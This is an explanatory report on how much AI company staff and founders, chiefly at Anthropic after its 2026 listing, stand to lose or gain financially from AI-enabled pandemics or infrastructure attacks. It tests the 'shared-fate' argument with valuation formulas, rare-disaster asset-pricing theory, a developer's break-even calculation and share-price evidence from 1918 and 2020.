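# Business and financial exposure of AI firms to pandemics and infrastructure shocks

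## What AI company staff own and how a catastrophe could reach it

Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) pay their staff partly in equity, or part-ownership of the company. At the most successful of these companies, the equity is now worth far more than the salaries. A person's financial exposure to a disaster is how much the disaster would change their wealth, separate from any danger to their life. An AI developer in San Francisco might stay healthy at home throughout a pandemic and still lose a large amount of money because their employer's shares collapsed. They might instead become richer if the pandemic moved more of the world's work onto computers.

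This section is about misuse catastrophes, in which people use AI to do mass harm, for example by engineering a pandemic or attacking infrastructure such as a power grid. It focuses mainly on how the shock itself would reduce shareholders' wealth, though fines, lawsuits, bans and boycotts might follow and add to their losses.

### The shared-fate argument

This exposure matters to the shared-fate argument, which holds that AI developers will prevent catastrophes because they would suffer from them too. The premise that they would suffer is hard to dispute if the catastrophe is human extinction. It is weaker for a disaster that kills a small part of the population, because people with money and jobs they can do from home are more likely than most to avoid harm. For that kind of disaster, the argument has to rest largely on the claim that developers own shares whose value a catastrophe would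 destroy, which gives them a selfish reason to prevent it.

Some disasters spare technology firms or benefit them. If a pandemic raises demand for software that replaces absent workers, the owners of that software profit while other people die.

A little arithmetic shows how much the argument needs. Suppose that a safeguard costs a developer an amount G in equity value, perhaps because a rival gets its product out first. Suppose also that dropping the safeguard raises the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and that the catastrophe would cost the developer L. Financial self-interest favors keeping the safeguard only if

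Δp × L > G.

This inequality leaves out the harm to everyone else, and L cannot exceed what the developer owns. For someone with $40 million in equity, an added one-in-a-thousand chance of losing all of it is an expected loss of $40,000, or 0.1% of the stake. A delayed product launch can easily move a share price by more than that. Criminals might also use a rival's model, in which case a developer's own care gives little protection against the loss. If the disaster would make the developer richer, L is negative and the financial form of the argument fails whatever the values of Δp and G. The size and sign of L therefore matter, and estimating them requires knowing what developers own.

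### Shares, options and share grants

A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after it has paid its staff, suppliers and lenders. AI companies usually grant new employees options rather than outright shares. An option is a right to buy one share at a fixed exercise price. If the exercise price is $3 and the share trades at $83, the option is worth at least $80. If the share trades below $3, nobody would use the option. Companies also grant shares, usually as restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once the employee has worked for an agreed period. Employees who leave before then normally forfeit the undelivered shares.

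While a company is private, its staff have no open market in which to sell their shares. They depend on occasional sales, often called tender offers, in which the company lets outside investors buy from them. After a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), in which the company sells shares to the public, the shares trade on a stock exchange at a price that changes by the second. Insiders usually still have to wait for the end of a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell some or all of their shares. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* gives the customary length as 180 days.

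### Holdings at Anthropic

The best figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because listed companies must publish what they owe their staff. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, under the symbol ANT. Anthropic (2026) reported an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each.

The company had about 5,300 employees as of September 30. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) used an earlier filing to count around 1.8 billion staff options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) used the slightly lower totals in the final prospectus, which were 1,774,342,693 options and 1,026,660,010 share grants. At $83 a share, these were worth $232.5 billion before option holders pay about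 $5.2 billion to exercise their options. The table uses the final counts, subtracts the exercise cost and ignores tax.

| Share price | Options, net of exercise cost | Share grants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offer price) | $142.1 billion | $85.2 billion | $227.3 billion |
| $97.17 (close on November 19) | $167.2 billion | $99.8 billion | $267.0 billion |
| $81.91 (close on November 24) | $140.2 billion | $84.1 billion | $224.3 billion |

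These options barely magnify losses from a fall in the share price. If the share price halved from $83, an option at the average exercise price would lose 52% of its value, and the share price would have to fall by more than 96% before the option became worthless. Recent recruits may hold options with exercise prices much higher than the average.

According to EconoTimes, none of the share grants in the count had met their service condition on the day trading began. More than a third of the pool therefore consists of shares that people will receive only if they keep working for Anthropic. Staff dismissed because of a disaster could lose these grants even if the share price later recovered.

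Dividing the pool by the number of employees gives an average of about $43 million each, though this is a poor guide to what anyone has. The prospectus figures are not broken down by holder, and they leave out shares that staff already own outright. The pool very likely includes former staff too, which would make the average too high for current staff. The sale rules suggest this, because they cover a group that includes current and former employees and consultants as well as non-founder directors and officers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The group could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day, capped at 10% of its holdings. This implies that it holds close to 3.2 billion shares and awards, about 350 million more than the options and grants alone.

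Published figures for individual fortunes are estimates from models. Cameron cites one by Hill.com in which nearly every employee is a millionaire on paper, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million and 600 early employees have more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, cites a CNBC estimate of at least 400 for that last group. The two numbers are compatible, but the gap between them suggests how rough the estimates are.

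### When staff can sell

Lock-up rules limit how much of this wealth a person could have moved elsewhere before a shock. Fore reports that non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and that another 35% becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 results. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the lock-up lasts at most 180 days for most holders, until mid-May 2027, and could end earlier, after the first-quarter results.

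Other restricted shares become sellable on a separate schedule. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists blocks of 303 to 353 million shares on December 15, January 5, January 19 and February 2, then 1.7 billion just after the annual results. Staff who still can't sell may therefore see the price drift down as other people do. Something similar happened at Cerebras, an AI chipmaker that listed about six months before Anthropic. Its shares fell sharply, which hurt employees who had held on to theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

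Staff exposure therefore depends heavily on when a catastrophe happens. If a misuse catastrophe happened in December 2026, Anthropic's staff would still hold at least nine tenths of their stock. By 2028 they will have had many months to sell whatever has vested and move the money into less risky investments.

They might not do so, however. Early in 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, and investors had as much as $6 billion ready to buy them. SightsIn Plus, citing unnamed sources, reported that the sale fell short of that sum because many employees chose to keep their shares. The evidence is thin, and the holders may have expected the price to rise, as it later did. Still, it suggests that a good part of the staff's exposure is voluntary.

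### The founders and the 80% pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they sold 23,648,646 shares, which is the total Anthropic attributes to selling stockholders, so no other insider sold in the offering. Each founder sold less than 1.5% of their stake and has 237 to 241 million shares left, worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (2026). The founders face the longest lock-up, of up to 365 days, though Canelakes notes that they may be able to sell a portion after about 180 days.

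Almost all of the founders' wealth is therefore exposed, but their standard of living hardly is. If Anthropic's shares went to zero, each founder would still have the after-tax proceeds of the November sale. An ordinary employee with most of a family's savings in unvested grants has less wealth but faces a greater risk of hardship.

The founders have also each pledged to give 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price, to philanthropic causes. A founder who means to keep the pledge would bear only a fifth of any fall in the shares' value, and the intended charities would bear the rest. How much this weakens the incentive depends on how much the founder cares about those charities and whether the gifts happen. The company's filing, as quoted by Canelakes, describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no date and no named recipients.

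About half of employees have made a similar choice by joining a donation program in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. Canelakes reports a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching gifts at $95 a share. For an employee who cares about the cause, a crash would destroy the value of those gifts as well as their own shares.

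A person can help control Anthropic without keeping a fortune at stake in it. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, through a company of their own. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and keep a say in how the founders' company votes. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its trustees as "financially disinterested". That may be a sensible way to choose trustees, but it means they have no shares of their own to give them a reason to be careful.

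### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI staff hold equity in a company that is still private. According to the broker IG, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, a few days after Anthropic did. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. Until then, staff can sell their shares mainly when the company arranges for investors to buy them. In a crisis, those investors could decline to buy, leaving staff with no quick way to sell and no daily share price by which to measure their losses.

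Google DeepMind's researchers receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet. Most of Alphabet's income comes from advertising, so a blow to AI alone would hurt them less than it would hurt Anthropic's researchers, but a general collapse in advertising might hurt them more. Their shares also give them an indirect stake in Anthropic. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic and Amazon owns nearly 15%, according to Dina (2026), in *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*.

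SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, took over xAI, his AI company, in February 2026 and listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The value of xAI developers' equity therefore depends on launches and satellite internet as well as on AI models.

### Four channels from a shock to a fortune

A catastrophe can affect all this wealth through four channels. It may not act through all of them, and it could raise the wealth's value through one while lowering it through another.

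A catastrophe could raise or lower an AI company's revenue by changing demand for AI. Customers who go bankrupt stop paying for it, but those whose workers are ill or afraid to travel may buy more. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

The company must also be able to operate. Even with strong demand, an AI firm earns nothing from its customers while its data centers have no power or its network connections are down. Over a longer period, it also needs new chips and healthy engineers. An attack on the grid would harm the company most directly by disrupting its operations.

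AI firms sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often with minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, against $131 billion on hand. By the final prospectus, committed infrastructure spending had reached $900.9 billion. Shareholders are paid last, so if revenue fell for long enough, these suppliers could end up with most of what the company was worth.

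The fourth channel is the value that investors put on future profits, which can change even when the other three channels don't. Investors discount future profits at a yearly rate, which rises when they perceive more risk. Much of the price of an AI share depends on profits that are years away. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford University, whom Cameron interviewed, thinks Anthropic has to grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". Such a valuation can change quickly even without a catastrophe. In the company's first week on the market, the shares lost 16% between the close on November 19 and the close on November 24, which took about $43 billion off the value of the staff's options and grants.

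## Theory of how a disaster changes the value of a share

Economists have a simple formula that joins these channels together. It starts from the idea that a company is worth all the cash its owners will ever get from it, with distant cash counting for less than near cash. The relevant cash is free cash flow, which is what a company has left each year after paying for its operations and for investments such as chips and buildings. Call next year's free cash flow C, its yearly growth after that g, and the discount rate r. The company's value P is then

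P = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). As long as r is larger than g, the terms shrink and the endless sum comes to

P = C / (r − g).

If r = 8% and g = 5%, the company is worth 33.3 times next year's free cash flow. Next year's cash makes up less than 3% of that value, and about three quarters comes from cash arriving more than ten years from now.

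### Four cases

The table applies the formula to four ways a catastrophe might affect an AI company. The company's yearly revenue is 10C, so its yearly costs are 9C.

| Case | What changes | Value afterwards | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | C rises 10% for good, r falls to 7% | 55.0C | +65% |
| Outage, costs stop | The company loses 60 days of free cash flow, once | 33.2C | −0.5% |
| Outage, costs continue | The company loses 60 days of revenue, once | 31.7C | −5% |
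| Slump | C falls by a third for good, r rises to 10% | 13.3C | −60% |

The boom could follow a pandemic that pushed more of the world's work onto computers. The extra cash alone would raise the price by only 10%, and the lower discount rate accounts for the rest of the rise. In the slump, the lost cash alone would cut the price by 33%, and the higher discount rate alone would cut it by 40%.

A sixty-day outage costs a technology company's shareholders little if customers then return. Even if all the company's costs continued, the outage would have to last two years to do as much damage as the slump. A rise in the discount rate from 8% to 9% lowers the share price by 25%, as much as ten months without any revenue would. The loss to shareholders therefore depends mostly on how long the damage lasts, whether costs fall along with revenue, and how investors feel about the future afterwards.

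Fixed costs also mean that a smaller fall in revenue can cause the slump. If the company can't cut its costs, a lasting fall in revenue of just 3.3% is enough to reduce free cash flow by a third, whereas revenue would have to fall by a third if costs shrank in line with it.

### Where the formula breaks down

The results depend on the starting numbers. With growth of 3% instead of 5%, the boom raises the share price by 38% and the slump lowers it by 52%. With growth at 5%, if the discount rate in the boom fell to 7.5% instead of 7%, the price would rise by 32%, about half as much. The price is very sensitive to small changes in r or g when the two are close, and the formula gives no price when they are equal.

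A young AI company also fits the formula badly. Its free cash flow may be negative while it builds capacity, and its growth rate may be far above any plausible discount rate for some years. Analysts usually forecast such a company year by year and apply the formula only to the mature business they expect at the end. Even more of the estimated value then lies in the distant future, where the discount rate has the greatest effect.

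The formula treats a change in the discount rate as permanent, but a panic may pass. If the rate rose to 10% for two years and then went back to 8%, with free cash flow unchanged, the price should fall by only 3.6%. Investors in a panic do not know when it will end, so the price may fall much further before it recovers. Staff would lose little in that case unless they had to sell at the bottom, when they could lose a lot.

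The formula's most serious omission is bankruptcy. It assumes that a company can lose 60 days of revenue, pay all its bills and carry on. A company without enough cash has to borrow, sell new shares at a low price or default. If it defaults, its shareholders may end up with nothing, even though the business would have been worth almost as much as before.

Debt has a similar effect in slower disasters. Suppose a company worth 33.3C owes its lenders 10C, which leaves 23.3C for shareholders. If the slump reduces the company's value to 13.3C, only 3.3C is left for shareholders after the debt is repaid, a loss of 86%. If the company owed 13.3C or more, they would lose everything. Compute commitments can increase shareholders' losses in the same way.

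### Why investors fear rare disasters

The discount rate accounts for much of the change in share values in both the boom and the slump, so the theory also has to explain the discount rate. Investors can always keep their money in government bills, which are short-term loans to a government, so they buy shares only if they expect to earn more. In the G7 group of rich countries, shares have returned about 7 percentage points a year more than bills, according to *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Barro, 2006). This gap puzzled economists because, in a standard model, the ordinary ups and downs of the economy justify a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points.

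Barro built on the economist Thomas Rietz's idea that investors also fear rare disasters. He counted 60 times during the twentieth century when output per person fell by at least 15% in one of 35 countries, which implies a 1.7% chance that a given country enters such a disaster in a given year. The falls averaged 29%, and the worst was 64%. Barro traced them to wars and depressions, though he mentioned epidemics as a possible cause of others. Adding these disasters to the model raises the predicted gap to 3.6 points, or 5.4 points for shares in companies with a typical amount of debt.

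An extra dollar is worth more to people who have just become poorer. Investors will pay a high price for an asset that keeps its value in a disaster, because it provides money when they need it most. They demand a discount on an asset that would collapse in one. The discount gives them a higher return in ordinary years to make up for the loss in a disaster year.

Tsai and Wachter (2015), in *Disaster Risk and Its Implications for Asset Pricing*, give a general formula for this extra return. In its simplest form, the part due to disasters is

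extra yearly return = λ × (m − 1) × d,

where λ is the yearly chance of a disaster, m is how many times more a dollar is worth during the disaster than before it, and d is the fraction of the asset's value that the disaster destroys. To find m, economists use a number called relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly people dislike large losses. Barro gives its usual range as 2 to 5. At a risk aversion of 4, a 29% fall in consumption makes an extra dollar worth 3.9 times as much. The next table combines this figure with Barro's 1.7% chance.

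| What the disaster does to the share's value | Extra yearly return that investors require |
|---|---|
| Destroys it | 5.0 points |
| Lowers it by 60%, as in the slump | 3.0 points |
| Lowers it by 29%, in line with the economy | 1.4 points |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0 |
| Raises it by 65%, as in the boom | −3.2 points |

A negative figure means investors would accept a lower return than on a safe asset, much as people pay for insurance they expect to lose money on. The 1.4 points for an average share are well below Barro's result, mainly because this calculation uses only the average disaster, and the worst disasters count for far more than the average one when people are this risk-averse.

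One weakness of the theory is that its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The extra return Barro calculates for companies with debt drops from 5.4 points to 2.4 if risk aversion is 3 instead of 4. Critics whom Tsai and Wachter discuss also object that real disasters unfold over time, as the Great Depression did over about four years. In the simple model, replacing a 1% yearly chance of a sudden 25% fall with a 4% chance of a 7% fall cuts the extra return from 4.8 points to about 0.3. Tsai and Wachter reply that most of the extra return comes back if bad years tend to follow one another and people dislike being left in uncertainty. Both conditions seem to fit a long pandemic.

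### If investors think AI shares are disaster-proof

The yearly chance of a disaster and the value of a dollar during one are the same for every share, so differences between shares come from how much each would lose. *Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix, 2012) gives every asset a recovery rate, the fraction of its dividends that survives a disaster. The rate is 1 for an asset that loses nothing and 0 for one that is destroyed or confiscated. Assets with high expected recovery have high prices and low future returns.

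Suppose that an AI company's discount rate is 8%, and that 1.4 points of it exist because investors expect its shares to fall with the economy in a disaster. If investors decide that AI shares would not fall at all, the rate drops to 6.6%. With growth still at 5%, the price rises by nearly 90%. Technology shares did well in 2020, which gave investors some reason to believe that AI shares would hold up.

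Such a belief makes staff richer in calm times but increases how much they can lose. If a disaster then cut the company's cash by 29% and investors went back to a rate of 8%, the share price would fall by 62%. Without the earlier optimism, it would have fallen by 29%.

A misuse catastrophe could also make people expect more disasters, because other attackers would see that an attack with AI can succeed. An earthquake, by contrast, does little to change the chance of an earthquake elsewhere. If the perceived yearly chance of a disaster doubled, every figure in the last table would double. Such beliefs have changed a lot in the past. Wachter (2020) estimated the chance of an economic disaster implied by American share prices, and found that it peaked at 14% between 1910 and 1945.

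The whole discount rate need not rise, because the return on safe assets changes as well. Frightened people save more, which pushes safe interest rates down. In Barro's model this effect is so strong that share prices rise when disasters become more likely. Raising the yearly chance of a disaster from zero to 1.7% raises share prices from 9.7 to 19.6 times earnings. Gabaix calls this kind of result anomalous and recommends a version of the model in which people's wish to save depends less on their fear of risk. The assumed rise to 10% in the slump is therefore plausible, but it depends on fear of risk raising the discount rate by more than the fall in safe rates lowers it.

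Human extinction affects interest rates differently, because nobody would be left to spend what people had saved. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that expecting either extinction from AI or very fast growth would raise interest rates. Long-term rates were low in 2023, so the paper concludes that either such upheaval was far off or markets were badly underestimating it. A reader's comment on Chow and colleagues' *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* suggests that markets might underestimate it because traders earn money by picking shares that will outperform others, and no client pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. If that is right, the share prices of AI companies may contain very little information about extreme risks.

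### AI shares as a hedge against AI

Some investors may buy AI shares because they fear AI will take their livelihoods. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) reported a joke among financiers that people should invest as a hedge against this loss. A worker whom AI replaced would lose a salary but own part of the AI industry.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI that raises the world's total consumption by half. Most of the gains go to people who own private AI companies. The typical household's share of total consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less than before. Dividends on publicly traded AI shares more than triple, so those shares pay out most when the household is worse off.

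In this model, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity makes AI shares trade at 26.5 times their dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. If the chance is 0.1%, the two valuations are nearly equal. Extinction weakens the effect, because a hedge has no value if nobody survives. If a fifth of singularities ended in extinction, AI shares would trade at 1.7 times the valuation of other shares instead of twice.

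The premium also depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy founders' stakes and shares in private companies. Chen finds that most of the premium would vanish if they could buy all of these. As companies such as Anthropic list their shares, the premium in their price may therefore shrink.

The evidence for the model is loose. Chen observes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the wider S&P 500 since 2015, but higher profits explain part of that. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and he warns in the preface of small mathematical errors in how they handled extinction. The basic logic is still sound, and it matches the rare-disaster theory, in which people pay more for assets that do well when they themselves do badly.

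Chen's upheaval makes the world richer, whereas a misuse catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or a long blackout would make it poorer. AI shares would protect their owners in a pandemic only if AI companies' profits rose while most other incomes fell, as in the boom. An investor who rightly held them as a hedge against mass unemployment could still lose heavily in an attack on the power grid.

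AI shares are a particularly poor hedge for the people who build AI. A nurse's or lawyer's salary may fall when AI shares rise, so owning some can offset the loss. But if an AI company fails, its developers can lose their salary, unvested grants and savings together.

Some donors who worry about AI use a related strategy called mission hedging, which means buying shares in the companies whose success would make the problem worse. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors have more to spend on safety when they think it matters most. If AI stalls, they have less money but also less to worry about. The strategy works as long as the share price rises with the danger. It would fail in a catastrophe that ended in a slump, because donors would have the least money when it was most needed.

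### When ownership itself fails

A hedge also pays out only if stock markets and property rights survive. In his model, Barro assumes that ownership is secure and limits companies' debts so that no company can go bankrupt. He acknowledges in a footnote that ownership is not always secure. Russian shareholders risked losing their property altogether in the revolution of 1917. During Germany's great inflation, the stock market value of the carmaker Daimler fell to that of 327 cars. Fear of war reparations and of a Communist takeover may explain part of that fall.

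Barro's figures show that government bills were a safer place to put money than shares in the Great Depression, but not in the Second World War. In the Depression, bills gained an average of 7.5% a year after inflation while shares lost 15.3%. In the war, bills lost 18.0% a year and shares lost 13.5%. Barro suggests that gold, diamonds, people's own skills and perhaps Swiss bank accounts would have served better in wartime.

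Markets take some account of threats to ownership. Hong Kong's promised autonomy from mainland China runs until 2047, and doubts about what happens to land leases after that have lowered the prices of some homes by around 8%, according to *Political Uncertainty and Asset Valuation*. The discount grows as 2047 approaches. It is modest because buyers expect to pay higher ground rent, not to lose their homes. No comparable market exists for the chance that shares in an AI company will stop giving their holders any claim on it.

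Advanced AI might threaten ownership even without violence. The LessWrong essay *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a scenario in which some owners make laws and finance so complicated that they can legally take others' wealth. It predicts that capital will matter more once AI can do most work, but that today's owners will probably not keep theirs. This is speculation, but it applies to AI company staff as much as to anyone else. Their shares can protect them through an upheaval only if courts and exchanges still work afterward.

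### One insider's calculation

The developer in the earlier example, with $40 million in their employer's shares, would lose $24 million in the slump. Suppose the company could release a model earlier by weakening a safeguard, which would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leads to the slump. The developer's expected loss would increase by 0.001 × $24 million, or $24,000. If the earlier release raised the share price by 1%, they would gain $400,000, almost 17 times as much.

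The expected loss equals the expected gain when the weaker safeguard adds 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the chance of the slump. This threshold is the same however many shares a developer holds, because holding ten times as many multiplies both the loss and the gain by ten. Giving staff more shares therefore does not by itself make caution more profitable for them. That depends on how far the price would fall in a catastrophe compared with how far it would rise on an earlier release.

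| Price gain from earlier release | Break-even if the catastrophe costs 5% | Break-even if it costs 60% | Break-even if it costs 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 points | 0.17 points | 0.1 points |
| 1% | 20 points | 1.7 points | 1 point |
| 5% | 100 points | 8.3 points | 5 points |

An AI company's shares can move by 1% on an ordinary day, so a 1% gain from beating a rival to market would not be unusually large. But many releases would have no lasting effect on the price, and a safeguard that costs a company almost nothing is worth keeping even if it reduces risk only slightly.

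The calculation also assumes that a catastrophe leads to a slump. If the boom were just as likely, the average outcome would be a gain of 2.5%, and a developer who cared only about average wealth would have no financial reason to prevent the catastrophe.

#### Risk aversion and diversification

For most people, losing $24 million out of $40 million hurts more than gaining $24 million helps, so a risk-averse developer will give up some expected profit to avoid the risk of that loss. The next table shows the break-even for the same 1% gain and 60% loss, using the standard measure of risk aversion from the rare-disaster models. It also varies how much other wealth the developer has that would keep its value in the catastrophe.

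| Relative risk aversion | No other wealth | $10 million elsewhere | $40 million elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only averages matter) | 1.7 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 2 | 0.66 points | 0.86 points | 1.16 points |
| 4 | 0.20 points | 0.39 points | 0.78 points |
| 5 | 0.10 points | 0.25 points | 0.62 points |

The result depends heavily on risk aversion. A developer whose risk aversion is at the top of the usual range, and whose wealth is all in company shares, would be roughly indifferent about taking the 0.1-point risk in the example. This is the strongest case for the claim that owning shares makes people careful.

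Few of the richest insiders are likely to fit this description. The standard measure treats a fall from $40 million to $16 million as just as painful as a fall from $40,000 to $16,000, and most people would disagree. Someone with $16 million left can still pay for a house, school fees and retirement. Skilled engineers can expect to earn a good living elsewhere unless the catastrophe ruins the whole industry. Both facts move the break-even back up toward the top row.

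Diversification also weakens a developer's reason to be careful. Any financial adviser would tell a developer to sell some shares and spread the money around. In the table, a developer with a risk aversion of 4 and another $40 million in safe assets tolerates nearly four times as much added risk as one with no other assets. The true effect is probably smaller, because assets that are safe in normal times may fail in a catastrophe, as government bills did in wartime.

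Timing also matters, because criminals may need years to turn a model into a weapon. If the developer sells half their shares at the higher price before then, the possible loss drops to $12 million and the break-even for someone who cares only about averages doubles to 3.3 points. A person who expects the world to end soon may care even less about later losses. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes this argument for whole societies, where a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so weakens their incentive to pay for preventing it.

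#### Other firms and other motives

Suppose there is an 80% chance that attackers could get the same help from a rival's model. Weakening the safeguard then adds only 0.02 points to the chance of catastrophe, and the developer's expected loss falls from $24,000 to $4,800. If every company reasons this way, the total risk may become much larger than any of them intended.

An investor who owns shares in all the leading AI companies has better reasons to be careful than most staff, who own shares in only one and keep the full benefit of beating the others. When one company takes customers from another, the investor's loss on the second largely cancels their gain on the first, but the added risk of a slump affects all their shares. Google is partly in this position because it owns a stake in Anthropic.

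Fear for their own life gives a developer little extra incentive to keep safeguards strong if the possible catastrophe is limited in size. If a catastrophe would kill one person in 100, a weaker safeguard that made it 0.1 percentage points more likely would raise the developer's own risk of death by one in 100,000. Even a developer who valued their life at $1 billion would count that as a loss of only $10,000.

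Concern for other people can easily outweigh these financial incentives. A catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity would kill about 80 million people, so an extra 0.1-point chance of it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. A developer who values each stranger's life at more than $5 of their own money would give up the $400,000 to avoid that risk. If AI developers are careful, the reason is far more likely to be ordinary decency than their shares. But moral motives can favor early release just as strongly if the developer thinks that a reckless rival would otherwise take the lead, or that better AI will soon cure diseases.

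## Share prices in the pandemics of 1918 and 2020

The developer's calculation depends on whether AI shares would boom or slump after a catastrophe. For a pandemic, the closest evidence is how other companies' shares moved during COVID-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920. Nobody used AI to cause either, but an engineered pandemic would bring the same kinds of illness, closures and fear.

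### Technology shares from 2020 to 2022

American share prices peaked on February 19, 2020. By March 23, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, had lost 34%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite had lost 30%. Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft fell almost as much as the rest of the market, according to the Toulouse School of Economics.

The recovery was much more uneven. According to The Hill's *Tech firms emerge as big winners in new COVID-19 economy*, the Nasdaq was back above its January level in early May, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 big companies, was still down about 15%. The five technology giants had together regained their losses by mid-April, while the rest of the S&P 500 did not stay above its starting level until November. Calcea (2021) calculated in *Pandemic winners and losers* that by the end of the year the five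 were worth 52.8% more than a year earlier and the rest only 13.3% more. The Nasdaq gained 43.6% in 2020 and the S&P 500 gained 16.3%.

In 2020, technology companies' share prices depended more on what the companies sold, and to whom, than on the fact that they ran on software. Shares in Booking.com, Expedia, Uber and Lyft sank to about 40% of their January value in late March because these companies sold travel. Google and Facebook shares recovered more slowly than Amazon's, and the Toulouse School of Economics suggests that this was because companies had cut their advertising.

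The boom reversed in 2022. Inflation had risen sharply, and the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 4%. The table shows changes in share prices, excluding dividends. Its last column includes 2021, when most of these prices rose.

| | 2020 | 2022 | End of 2019 to end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +16.3% | −19% | +19% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +43.6% | −33% | +17% |
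| Microsoft | +41% | −29% | +52% |
| Alphabet | +31% | −39% | +32% |
| Amazon | +76% | −50% | −9% |
| Nvidia | +122% | −50% | +148% |
| Zoom | +396% | −63% | 0% |

Over the three years to the end of 2022, the Nasdaq gained slightly less than the S&P 500, so its lead from 2020 had disappeared. Among the three large cloud companies, Microsoft and Alphabet kept a good part of their gains, while Amazon ended below its starting price. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, was still worth about two and a half times as much as before the pandemic. Little of that increase came from the current AI boom, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT only a month before the period ended.

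Revenue at Zoom, the video meeting company, was about seven times as high in the year to January 2023 as three years earlier, but its share price at the end of 2022 was the same as at the end of 2019. Investors in 2020 had paid for even faster growth. An employee with $1 million in Zoom shares at the end of 2019 had about $5 million a year later, and $1 million again at the end of 2022 if they had not sold.

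### What separated winners from losers

Many economists studied these price movements with event studies, which measure how far share prices moved around an event beyond what the wider market explains. A common version calculates

abnormal return = R − α − β × M,

where R is the share's return and M is the market's return, both measured above the return on government bills. The number β describes how strongly the share usually follows the market, and α is what it usually earns when the market does not move.

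Suppose a share with a β of 1.2 and an α of zero falls by 30% when the market falls by 30%. The formula predicts a fall of 36%, so the abnormal return is +6 percentage points. An event study would count this share among the winners, although its owners have lost 30% of their investment. Insiders' wealth depends on the total price change, so abnormal returns can make a company look like a safer investment than it was.

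In *Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19*, Ramelli and Wagner (2020) applied the method to the Russell 3000, an index that covers about 98% of the value of American shares. They estimated each share's usual behavior from daily prices in 2019, and then tracked it from January 2 to March 20, 2020. After adjustment for the market, telecoms, food shops and utilities did relatively well, while energy, transport and consumer services did worst. Before that adjustment, shares in every industry had lost value.

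Ramelli and Wagner also compared companies within the same industry. Until late February, investors mainly sold shares in companies that traded with China. A company whose exposure to China was one standard deviation above average returned 2.1% less than one with average exposure. From February 24, investors sold shares in companies with a lot of debt or little cash, even those with no international business. Ramelli and Wagner conclude that financial weakness made the damage from the disease worse.

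The method works best when the news arrives on a single day, but in 2020 it arrived over many weeks. An oil price war also broke out on the weekend of March 7, which makes it hard to say how much of the later fall in energy shares came from the virus.

Pagano, Wagner and Zechner (2021), in *Disaster Resilience and Asset Prices*, tracked American shares through 2020. They classed a company as resilient if its work required little physical contact among staff or with customers. From late February to late March, resilient companies returned about 5% more than standard risk factors predicted, and vulnerable companies about 7% less. From late March to December, vulnerable companies did better than resilient ones on the same measure. Most of this reversal had happened by June, as news about vaccines improved.

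The risk adjustment probably explains why that reversal seems to conflict with the year-long surge in technology shares. The standard factors include a company's size, its profitability and how expensive its shares are relative to its assets. Large, profitable companies with expensive shares tended to rise together in 2020, so the adjustment removes much of what the technology giants had in common.

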